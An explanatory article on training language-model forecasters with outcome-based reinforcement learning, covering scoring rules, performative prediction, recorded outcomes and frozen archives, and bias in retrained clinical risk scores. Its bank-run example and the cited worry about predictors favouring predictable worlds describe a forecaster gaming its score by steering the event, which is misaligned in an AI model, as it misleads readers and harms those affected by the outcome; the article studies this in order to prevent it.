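# Training predictors on outcomes their answers cannot change: recorded outcomes, frozen archives and withheld answers

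## When an answer can change the outcome it is scored on

Outcome-based training teaches a language model to forecast real events. The model receives a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June, and answers with a probability. Once the result is known, the trainers score the probability against it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make better-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to mark the answers by hand, because the score is calculated from the actual result.

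The scoring rules behind this method were developed around problems like weather forecasting, where the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Forecasts about people can change what happens. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to borrowers whom a model rates as risky, and the higher payments make default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads governments to impose social distancing, after which infections fall and the forecast looks wrong. Social scientists have argued about such cases since at least 1928, according to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued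 Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), and machine-learning researchers now call the phenomenon performative prediction.

An answer's influence on its own outcome is mostly a nuisance in ordinary forecasting, but it is a worse problem in training because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score. If people read the model's answers and act on them before the event, an answer can score well either by being accurate or by pushing the event towards a result that is easy to predict, and the score alone does not show which happened.

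### Episodes, outcomes and scores

In each round of this training, called an episode, the model gets a question, may do some research, answers, and receives a score. The outcome is the event or quantity the trainers score the answer against. In the interest-rate example, it is 1 if the bank cuts rates and 0 if it does not. A rollout is one complete attempt at an episode, including every search the model runs.

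Trainers usually collect several rollouts on the same question. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) collect four and use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to reinforce the ones that scored above the group's average.

Honest answers have to earn the best expected score. A proper scoring rule ensures this as long as the answer does not affect the outcome. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% cannot expect a better score from any other answer than from 70%. If every other answer has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. Two strictly proper rules are the most widely used.

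The Brier score is the squared difference (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is the score of an unskilled predictor according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026). This 0.25 baseline doesn't apply to benchmarks with many possible answers, where researchers often sum the squared differences over all the options. On the test questions in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 12 models scored 0.546, which is better than the score of about 0.77 from spreading the probability evenly over the options.

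The logarithmic score is y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p), and higher is better. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Turtel and colleagues, who train with this score, keep every probability between 0.001 and 0.999.

It helps to see why the Brier score is proper, because the reason also shows where it breaks. Write q for the event's real probability. The expected Brier score then splits into two parts, as Boeken and colleagues set out:

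(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The left-hand term is the forecaster's error. The right-hand term is the unpredictability of the event, which peaks at 0.25 for a coin flip and is zero for a certainty. If q is a fixed fact about the world, the forecaster can only reduce the error, and the best answer is p = q. If the answer moves q, the forecaster can reduce the unpredictability too. Statisticians knew they were assuming that q was fixed. Boeken and colleagues point to a 1956 paper by McCarthy that lists, among its assumptions, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

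### The independence condition

For training, the assumption takes this form:

P(Y | x, do(p)) is the same for every answer p.

Y is the outcome, and x is the question together with its context, such as the date and the available evidence. The notation do(p), from the study of causation, means that someone sets the answer to p by hand and leaves everything else alone. The condition requires that, for a given question and context, the outcome has the same distribution whatever the model answers.

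The "do" matters because a good forecaster's answers correlate strongly with outcomes. High forecast probabilities of a rate cut tend to precede rate cuts, since the same weak employment figures influence both the forecaster and the central bank. This correlation is harmless, because the condition requires only that the bank would have made the same decision if someone had replaced the model's 0.8 with 0.2.

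The condition is therefore about whether the answer can affect the outcome, and dates matter only indirectly. An outcome recorded before the question was asked meets the condition, because nothing the model says today can change a decision made last March. A prediction about next week can meet it too, if nobody who could affect the event sees the prediction until the event is over. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that saves its model's predictions at 20:00 and looks up the results at 20:30 the next day. One of its sample questions asks about the highest temperature in Dallas, and there the condition would hold even if the prediction were widely published. For a question about a share price, it would depend on who could see the prediction before the price was recorded.

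A model's answer can change the recorded outcome even when the event is long past, because that record is a data set entry written by a person or program. If a judge reads the answer before labeling an ambiguous event, the answer can influence the label. Turtel and colleagues prevent this by having a separate language model, which never sees the predictions, assign the labels. That model's mistakes add noise to the training, but the predictions cannot influence them.

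GRPO scores several different answers against one outcome, and the comparison is fair only if the outcome would have been the same under each of them. If the trainers had published one of four answers, people would have reacted to that one, and we wouldn't know what would have followed the other three. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this assumption in a proof about how GRPO treats proper scores. The proof assumes that the sampled forecasts are independent of the outcome they share, given the question, the date and the evidence gathered.

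*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls for a broader guarantee than the independence condition. In its "consequence-invariant" training, the objective and every update depend only on a fixed data set and the system's prior assumptions. This also rules out choosing between finished versions of a model by how well their predictions fared after release. The independence condition covers only one question and one score, so a training process could satisfy it in every episode and still let the effects of answers influence training between episodes.

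### A small model of influence

The damage is easiest to see in a linear model, where publishing the answer p makes the event's probability a + b·p. Here a is the probability after a published answer of 0, and b measures how strongly the answer influences the event. When b = 0, the independence condition holds. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the same kind of linear model for outcomes in general, and note that classical supervised learning assumes zero influence.

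With a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, the forecast has a lot of influence, as it might in a bank run where readers withdraw their money if a trusted forecaster says that others will. Exactly one forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that the published probability equals the event's probability given that it was published. It solves p = 0.1 + 0.7p, so p = 1/3. For most purposes this is the honest answer, because readers who plan around 1/3 do face a probability of 1/3. Its expected Brier score is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222.

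If the forecaster instead answers 0, the reassurance lowers the probability of the run to 0.1. The answer scores 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.100. The answer is off by ten percentage points, but its expected score is less than half the earlier one, and lower Brier scores are better.

| Published answer | Event's probability | Forecaster's error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
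|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

In the bottom row, declaring the bank run certain also scores better than the honest answer, though by a smaller margin. The declaration causes a panic that makes a run probable, and a probable run is easier to predict than one that could go either way. The score rewards this predictability regardless of whether the run is good or bad for anybody.

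Multiplying out the two parts gives an expected score of 0.1 + 0.5p − 0.4p², where lower is better. The score is highest at p = 0.625, so a learning algorithm that lowers it in small steps would move p to 1 from any starting point above 0.625 and to 0 from any starting point below, including the honest 1/3.

The result is weaker under the logarithmic score, but it still holds. The penalty for answering 0 is unlimited if the event happens, so the best answer in the same example becomes roughly 0.04. That answer has an expected penalty of about 0.45, compared with 0.64 for the self-fulfilling forecast.

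Much of this depends on the large b. For a two-outcome question and straight-line influence, the best answer under the Brier score differs from the event's resulting probability by at most half of b. With b = 0.05 that is 2.5 percentage points, which would be hard to notice. When b is below one half, the curve of expected Brier score is a valley instead of a hill, and the best answer can lie fairly close to the self-fulfilling one, as it does for a = 0.3 and b = 0.3. But with any influence, the two coincide only if the self-fulfilling forecast is exactly 0, 1/2 or 1.

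Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not guarantee self-fulfilling forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every such rule there are cases where exactly one self-fulfilling forecast exists but another answer scores better. This holds even when a change in the answer produces a smaller change in the probability. If the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth patterns, the best-scoring answer is almost surely not self-fulfilling, unless it rules some outcome out entirely.

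If a question has two outcomes and the trainers know an upper limit on the answer's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a scoring rule whose best answer comes as close as desired to the event's resulting probability. However, such a rule must make precision matter a great deal around some probabilities and hardly at all around others, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly drawn patterns of influence, the best-scoring forecast under the quadratic score, an equivalent of the Brier score, was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities that resulted from it.

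Asking for conditional forecasts does not fully solve the problem either. The question might be how much traffic each road will have given that drivers take it, so that the drivers' reaction is part of the question. Boeken and colleagues show what can still go wrong. Suppose jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster who falsely warns of a terrible jam on Route A sends everyone to Route B and gets a good score there. The forecaster is never penalized for the false warning, because nobody drives Route A to test it.

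Heitzig objects to treating influence itself as the fault, because people consult a forecaster in order to act on the answer, and a forecast without influence would be pointless. Heitzig sees the danger in questions with several self-fulfilling answers, such as 0.1 and 0.9 for the success of a start-up whose investors read the forecast. Any rule for choosing between those answers can serve a hidden preference. Heitzig seems right about why people use forecasts, but this account of the danger doesn't fully explain what training rewards. The bank-run example has only one self-fulfilling answer, and the score still favours giving a different one.

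In an Alignment Forum post about AI systems that only answer questions, Rubi and Johannes describe an extreme version of this worry. They argue that life is fairly chaotic, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones without living or free humans. A forecaster would need far more influence than any bank's newsletter to bring about such a world, but the incentive is the same as in the table, and it doesn't require ill will from the model or its makers.

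### Three ways to take the influence out of training

The remedies considered here keep the scoring rule unchanged and make b zero during training. They introduce two kinds of error, both of which arise because the model is trained in one setting and used in another.

Off-policy bias is the error that comes from training a model on data that arose under answers, decisions or research habits different from its own. The lender's files, for example, record how often risky-looking borrowers defaulted at the high interest rates an earlier model gave them. A new model trained on those files learns that default rate, even though it would offer the same people low-interest loans, which would change how often they default.

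Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it encounters in use, such as when a forecaster trained on municipal elections is asked about military coups. One such shift is hard to avoid if no answer affects an outcome during training. The training data then contain no examples of what happens when an answer does, and Rubi and Johannes consider it unclear how the model will behave among readers who react to its answers.

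When a model is scored against recorded outcomes, its answers cannot change those outcomes because the events are already over. Trainers collect questions about past events, store the results before the model sees the questions, and give the model only text from before the forecast date. In the work of Turtel and colleagues, all questions and outcomes existed before training began.

A frozen archive fixes the evidence as well. The model does its own research, but its tools return stored copies of old documents, so its searches and clicks never reach a live page. Forecast-Dojo provides 18.8 million news articles, limits each search to articles dated on or before the forecast date, and hides the recorded outcome from the model. When a task involves more than reading, trainers can restore the whole environment to a saved state before each rollout, which undoes any changes from earlier rollouts.

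Withholding live answers differs from using recorded outcomes because the event is still undecided when the model predicts it. The trainers keep the answer from every person and system able to affect the outcome, wait for the event to settle, and only then compute the score. Until then, the weather, voters or markets can still change the outcome, but the answer cannot. The original form of this arrangement is called the counterfactual oracle.

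## Training on questions whose outcomes are already recorded

An event that is already over can still be a real forecasting problem for a language model, because the model knows the world only up to the end of its training data, called its knowledge cutoff. If the data end in June 2024, the model has to predict the US election of November 2024, even though its trainers already know who won. *OpenForecaster*, a post about training forecasting models, explains that trainers use past events because they would have to wait weeks for a useful signal from future ones.

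### From a past date to a scored answer

The main example is *Future-as-Label*, in which Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. For each question, they took a date between July 1, 2024 and January 30, 2025 and froze a collection of English-language news at that date, leaving out articles with missing or unclear publication times. An automated pipeline then used only those articles to write a question about something that would be settled later. All the events came after Qwen's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not remember the answers.

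*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure and prints two examples of the model's input. In one, dated December 3, 2025, the question is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The input also includes rules for what counts (a written agreement signed for both governments does, a unilateral pause in the fighting does not) and summaries of ten news reports from the previous two weeks. The model has to produce a probability from this material.

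Good questions are hard to generate automatically. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions generated from daily news made forecasting models worse, and that selecting the questions carefully fixed this.

*Future-as-Label* uses a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to establish what happened. This model, called the resolver, reads news from after the forecast date and records whether the event occurred. Its weights stay fixed, and the researchers discard any question it cannot settle with high confidence. The resolver never sees the forecasts, so they cannot influence its mistakes, but a consistent mistake would still mislead the trained model. For example, if the resolver tended to miss reports of minor events and recorded them as not having happened, the trained model would learn to give minor events too low a probability. The researchers say that their automated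 pipeline may have biases and gaps in coverage.

Qwen answers each question four times, and each rollout consists of written reasoning that ends in a probability. The trainers apply the logarithmic score to all four rollouts and update the model after every batch of 32 questions. They make 160 updates, exactly one pass through the data. A second pass would risk memorization. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, avoid repeating questions because a model that sees a question again, after training has rewarded the right answer, starts to memorize the outcomes.

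### How four answers become an update

GRPO needs a number for each rollout that says how strongly to reinforce it. This number is the advantage. In the version that *Future-as-Label* uses, it is the rollout's score minus the average score of its group:

Aᵢ = S(pᵢ, y) − (1/K) · Σⱼ S(pⱼ, y)

Here pᵢ is the probability from rollout i, y is the recorded outcome, S is the scoring rule and K is the number of rollouts, here four. Training makes the whole text of a rollout, including the reasoning, more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

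Suppose the four answers to a question are 10%, 25%, 40% and 70%, and the event happened. Their logarithmic scores are −2.30, −1.39, −0.92 and −0.36, which average −1.24. The 70% answer beat the average by 0.88, so the algorithm reinforces it most. If the event did not happen, the ranking of the answers reverses. The right-hand column below shows each answer's average advantage over many such questions if one event in four happens.

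| Answer | Advantage if the event happened | Advantage if it did not | Average, if one in four happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.06 | +0.42 | +0.05 |
| 25% | −0.15 | +0.24 | +0.14 |
| 40% | +0.32 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| 70% | +0.88 | −0.68 | −0.29 |

On any single question, the most extreme answer on the right side scores best, even if it was reckless. The honest answer of 25% doesn't score best in either outcome column, only on average, so this kind of training needs thousands of questions.

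The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This is mostly harmless in mathematics problems, but it distorts probability forecasts. In the example, the four scores are more spread out when the event happens (a standard deviation of 0.71) than when it doesn't (0.42), so the division gives the rarer outcome less weight relative to the common one. The average advantage becomes 0.387 for the 10% answer and 0.380 for the 25% answer, so training slightly favors the overconfident forecast.

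Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this small tilt compounds during training. They simulated 20 categories of questions with known probabilities and trained a minimal model on them. With the division, its forecasts ended up at the lowest or highest probability available, 1% or 99%. To calculate calibration error, they grouped forecasts by stated probability and averaged the gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. The error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. A real language model predicting the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern: the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

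*Future-as-Label* has a smaller technical flaw in that it keeps its probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score is no longer strictly proper with such a limit, although this matters only when the outcome is nearly certain.

### One outcome scores every answer

Knowing whether the event happened is enough to score all four answers in the table, as well as any other probability the model might have given, such as 33%. This is the main advantage of recorded outcomes over most other records of past behavior.

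The log of a news site's recommender system, by contrast, shows which articles the system recommended and whether the user read them, but not how the user would have reacted to other articles. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call this bandit feedback. They describe such a log as biased, because it mostly contains articles the old system favored, and incomplete, because it has no reactions to articles the system left out.

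The usual correction is to weight each recorded reaction by the new system's probability of showing the item, divided by the old system's probability. If the old system showed an article to one user in 100 and the new one would show it to one in two, each recorded reaction to that article counts 50 times. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but a few heavily weighted reactions can change it a lot. Engineers often cap the weights for that reason, which brings back some of the bias.

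*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items in which the old system showed the best item least often. A learner that reweighted the recorded reactions found the best item, while one that didn't settled on middling items. Reweighting fails if the old system never showed an item, because there are no reactions to that item to reweight.

If the independence condition holds, a forecaster trained on recorded outcomes needs no correction for the answers it didn't give. Older forecasts, and the decisions people made because of them, may still have affected the outcome, which is a separate problem.

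Trainers who know the outcome could adjust the model's probability towards it directly, without reinforcement learning. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, do this to train a model that routes court documents. They give a short proof that one reinforcement scheme moves a model, on average, in exactly the direction that improves its Brier score. Since sampling only adds random variation to these updates, they would reserve reinforcement learning for cases where trainers see only the result of the chosen action.

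Turtel and colleagues accept that their reward amounts, on average, to ordinary likelihood training. They use reinforcement learning to train the model's reasoning. Nobody has a record of the ideal reasoning for a question about Russian ceasefires, so the trainers let the model try several approaches and reinforce the ones that led to a good score.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to predict which of two research ideas had done better on a benchmark. Models trained directly on the recorded winner were correct 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.35% for models trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning. This suggests that written reasoning can reduce accuracy, although the result may not carry over to forecasting because the models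 picked a winner rather than giving a probability.

### How much the models improved

Turtel and colleagues tested *Future-as-Label* on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with forecast dates after those of the training questions.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 |
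| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training cut the Brier score by 27% and roughly halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat a related untrained model with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of several answers helped far less, so the improvement didn't come only from smoothing out random variation. On another 500 questions from the researchers' own pipeline, the trained model scored 0.198 and the larger model 0.226.

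However, the model predicted poorly before training. Its score of 0.247 is about what one gets by answering 50% every time, and its logarithmic score was slightly worse than that. Some of the gain could come from learning that most of the events people ask about don't happen.

In the test set of the follow-up study by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always answered 28.5% would get a Brier score of 0.204 (lower is better). The untrained model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.186, and training on 7,076 questions lowered its score to 0.165. The base rate alone cannot explain scores that good, although the trained models did give more low probabilities than before. Training with the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score made almost no difference.

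*Future-as-Label* has four authors, all of whom work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the method. The company calls it "our core proprietary methodology" on its website, and in *Using the Future to Train Prediction Models* it announced a product that uses the method to generate training data. The researchers have released the model and the training data, so outsiders can check the results. They did not test what happens when people read the forecasts and the resulting events become training data. This is the study's biggest gap on the question of influence, because none of the forecasts in the experiment could influence the outcomes.

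For the same company's earlier system, Turtel and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, on more data, using the Brier score as the reward. Of the 110,000 training questions, 10,000 came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and a language model generated the other 100,000 from material such as news articles. Han and colleagues incorrectly describe all 110,000 as Polymarket events. For each Polymarket question, Turtel and colleagues picked a random date while the market was open and collected headlines published before that date.

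On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the best version scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. Market prices at the time of each question were much more accurate, scoring 0.151. Training on more data helped only modestly. A model trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone scored 0.199, and part of its gap from the best version may come from combining seven answers per question, which only the larger experiment did.

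Turtel and colleagues also ran a trading simulation in which the model bet one share on every test question. It made $52 on bets costing $433, mostly on questions where traders had been unsure. They added a cent to each price for fees and similar costs, but the simulated bets could not change the recorded prices, as larger bets would have in a real market.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Jeen, Aitchison and Mantic, 2026) describes a third system. Mantic builds AI forecasters, and the project used the training service of Thinking Machines Lab, which published the post on its site. The team trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", with eight rollouts per question. The model describes several scenarios for when the event might next occur and gives each a weight, and a program calculates the probability from the combined curve.

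Jeen and colleagues report results on a Metaculus score where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised their model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models they compared. This corresponds to a rise from about 65% to about 69% in the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what happened. They used the Brier score as the reward, and found it more stable in training than the logarithmic score.

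### Evidence that somebody else gathered

In all three systems the evidence was ready before training began. Mantic's research agents, for example, searched for information on every question, and the team stored the results as fixed prompts. This way the trainers only have to do the research once. Every rollout on a question also starts from the same evidence, so a difference in score between those rollouts can only come from what the model did with it.

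Fixing the material in the prompt limits what the model can learn, because the score rewards the best probability given that material. Training can teach the model to discount a politician's optimism about peace talks or to notice that a deadline is close, but not that one more article would have settled the question, since no rollout ever fetched one. The follow-up study by Turtel and colleagues instructs the model to widen its uncertainty when the context is too thin, which is good advice only if the model has no way to look for more information.

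Suppose the evidence in the prompt supports a probability of 30%. The best possible answer then has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Suppose also that one more search would turn up news that moves the probability to 5% in two cases out of three and to 80% in the third. A forecaster who ran the search would expect a score of 0.085. This improvement of 0.125 is larger than the gain from training in any of the systems above, but a model that trains only on prepared evidence never gets a reward for finding that news.

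Mantic's results support the same conclusion. Without the research and the scenario tools, training improved gpt-oss-120b by 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never matched the untrained model that had them. Mantic removed both together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The person or program that prepares the evidence also does part of the forecasting. In the other example prompt from Turtel and colleagues, the question is whether India and Russia will announce a new payment system by January 15, 2026. One article's summary includes a remark that the article gives no timeline for implementation by that date. A summary written without the question in mind would be unlikely to mention this. Each article also comes with a relevance rating. A model trained on such material may do worse when it works from raw search results. The test scores don't measure the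 effect of this distribution shift, because the test questions come with evidence prepared the same way.

Han and colleagues' main criticism of the 2025 system and of Mantic's is that neither trains the way a forecaster gathers information. Jeen and colleagues seem to agree, since they list letting the model search during training as one of their next steps.

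## Bias from records made under earlier forecasts and decisions

The model now in training cannot change a recorded outcome, but an older model may have influenced it. If a hospital's previous software flagged a patient as high-risk and a doctor then prescribed a drug, the patient's record includes the effect of that drug. A new model trained on such records still meets the independence condition, but it learns how often patients fall ill while the old software is in use, which can differ greatly from their risk once it is removed. The lender's files described earlier have this same off-policy bias.

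Decisions made without prompting from software can also bias the records. *From algorithms to action* gives the example of a model that accurately predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumor grew before treatment. Patients with faster-growing tumors have shorter survival, so a clinician who uses the model might decide against palliative radiotherapy for them. The model's accuracy does not justify that decision, because the model was accurate for patients who received the treatment customary at the time and did not account for how that treatment affected them.

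### The risk that a treatment hides

In an invented case, 1,000 similar surgical patients each have a 40% risk of a serious complication without a certain drug and a 10% risk with it. An old alert system flagged all of them, but the hospital had only 800 doses and drew lots to allocate them. Of the 800 patients who got the drug, 80 had the complication, as did 80 of the 200 who went without. The records therefore show 160 complications among 1,000 patients, or 16%.

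The 16% risk in this example is an average over patients who got the drug and patients who didn't under the hospital's old policy. No individual patient faced that risk. Suppose the hospital now replaces the alert with a model trained on these records, and its doctors give the drug only to patients whose predicted risk is above 20%. The model predicts a 16% risk for each of the next 1,000 patients like those in this example, so none of them gets the drug and about 400 have the complication. The prediction would have been correct if the hospital had kept treating four in five patients at random.

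To decide who needs the drug, doctors want the risk without it. The correction for recommender logs from the previous section works here as well. The policy to evaluate is now "treat nobody", so patients who got the drug have a weight of zero, and the rest have a weight of one divided by their chance of going without:

estimated untreated risk = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / P(no treatment | xᵢ)

Both sums run over the untreated patients. yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the complication and 0 otherwise, and xᵢ is everything the records contain about that patient from before the treatment decision. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting. Every patient had a one-in-five chance of going untreated, so every weight is 5, and the estimate is (5 × 80) / (5 × 200), or 40%.

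The estimate is correct on average but less precise, because it uses only the 200 untreated patients. Records of the 800 treated patients, however accurate, add nothing to the estimate of untreated risk. The standard error of a proportion r measured on n patients is √(r(1 − r)/n), or 3.5 percentage points here. If nobody had received the drug, the hospital would have had 1,000 untreated patients and a standard error of 1.5 points.

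With equal weights, the formula is just the average over untreated patients. The weights start to matter when doctors treat some kinds of patients more often than others. Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients have a high reading on a blood test and an untreated risk of 60%, while the other half have a low reading and an untreated risk of 20%. The average is still 40%, but the doctors favor patients with a high reading:

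| Blood test | Patients | Got the drug | Went without | Complications among those who went without | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 450 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Low | 500 | 350 | 150 | 30 | 3.33 |

The plain average over the untreated patients is 60 out of 200, or 30%, because most of the high-risk patients are missing from that group. Weighting corrects for their absence and gives (10 × 30 + 3.33 × 30) / 1,000, which is 40% again. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) names both mistakes as they arise in testing a model, not training it. Using everybody's outcomes leads to outcome bias (the 16%), and using only untreated patients can lead to selection bias (the 30%).

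### When no weighting can help

Now suppose the blood test influenced the doctors but was not recorded. An analyst sees only that 200 of 1,000 patients went without the drug, gives each of them a weight of 5, and gets 30%. More records of this kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. The same error occurs if a doctor treats the patients who look unwell and doesn't record how they looked. The method requires conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same recorded facts, the treated and the untreated would have had the same risk if given the same treatment.

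Reweighting also needs positivity, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of going without treatment. If all 1,000 patients got the drug, that chance was zero and the weight, 1/0, is undefined. The records would show the same 10% complication rate whether the untreated risk was 15% or 90%. A chance close to zero is nearly as bad. If 990 patients were chosen at random to get the drug and 10 went without it, the standard error of the estimated untreated risk is 15 percentage points, so the data fit a risk anywhere from about 10% to 70%.

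Real medical data often don't meet these conditions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that its example data supported neither positivity nor exchangeability, so the researchers could not use this weighting to check their model's predictions and relied on sensitivity analyses instead. I think this is usually the case outside randomized trials, because doctors have reasons for giving a treatment, and the stronger those reasons are, the fewer comparable patients go without it.

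### Replacing a score that doctors already use

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyze what happens when an organization retrains a risk score on data from people whose doctors could see the previous version. The original score estimates the probability of an event given a patient's characteristics, P(Y | X). The retrained score estimates something else:

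P(Y | X, do(compute the old score and share it))

A retrained score estimates the risk for a patient whose doctor has already seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. Once the new score replaces the old one, doctors no longer see the old score, so the new score is biased from its first day of use. The bias remains even if the retrained score fits its data perfectly.

In one of their examples, a score for predicting emergency hospital admissions correctly treats a certain drug as a risk factor, so doctors take patients off it. The next version of the score is trained on patient records from before the doctors stepped in and on admissions from afterwards. Many patients in those data have the drug on their record but stayed out of hospital, so the new score underestimates the drug's danger. Doctors who trust it may start prescribing the drug again.

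Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, describe the same risk for QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A high score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins, and a version retrained on the later outcomes would give similar patients too low a risk.

Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to estimate a person's risk of an emergency admission within a year. The third version came into use in 2012/13. The health service calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can see individual scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built the fourth version from records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when the third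 version was already in use.

The fourth version did better than the third on held-out records. The 50,000 people it ranked as highest-risk included about 4,000 more who later had an emergency admission or died than the third version's top 50,000. But the comparison is biased against the third version. If it flagged a patient and the doctor's response kept that patient out of hospital, the test counts the flag as a false alarm. The size of this bias depends on how often doctors acted on the scores and how well their actions worked.

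Liley and colleagues see no problem with retraining when nobody acts on the score, as when doctors use it only to tell patients what to expect. Otherwise, they suggest recording the interventions and modeling their effects, controlling the interventions directly, or withholding the score from a randomly chosen holdout group. They also study repeated retraining, which can make the scores settle down or swing back and forth.

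Interventions are hard to record fully. Chislett and colleagues point out that doctors combine a score with their own judgment, so nobody can say exactly how far the score influenced a decision to operate. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, reject training only on patients who had a score and received no treatment. Those patients went untreated partly because of their scores, which is the selection problem from the blood-test example.

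Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also note that even the first version of a predictor may have this bias. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure condition in pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Some women in the original training data may have taken aspirin because their doctors were worried about them, which would have lowered their recorded risk before any score existed.

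### Recovering the effect of old predictions

The analyst in the hospital example wanted to remove the effect of a drug, whereas Mendler-Dünner and colleagues treat the old prediction itself as the intervention. They ask what outcome a person with characteristics x would have had if the old model had given a different prediction, and whether logged data are enough to determine this.

Records made under an earlier model generally cannot show how much its predictions affected the outcomes. Most models are deterministic, so they always give the same prediction for the same characteristics. Suppose the old model's prediction was always equal to a characteristic x, and the average outcome in the records is 0.5x. Perhaps x has a direct effect of 0.5 and the prediction has none, or perhaps x contributes 0.2 and the prediction 0.3. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but they imply different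 outcomes when a new model predicts something other than x. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of data from a deterministic model can separate the two effects.

They also prove that the effect is recoverable in three situations, provided that someone logged the old predictions and that no hidden factor influenced both the predictions and the outcomes:

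- **The old predictions were partly random.** Some systems add noise to their outputs, for example to protect privacy. The data then support conclusions about any prediction that the old system had some chance of giving to a similar person. This is the positivity requirement again, and small amounts of noise only allow conclusions about small changes.
- **The old model was more complicated than the process it predicted.** If x affects the outcome along a straight line and the old prediction was x², any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction. This depends on knowing that the direct effect really is a straight line, and on the prediction having a simple additive effect.
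- **The old model gave only a few distinct outputs.** If an alert fires at a score of 70, patients at 69 and 71 are nearly identical, but only one of them triggers it. A sudden jump in outcomes at 70 measures the effect of the alert.

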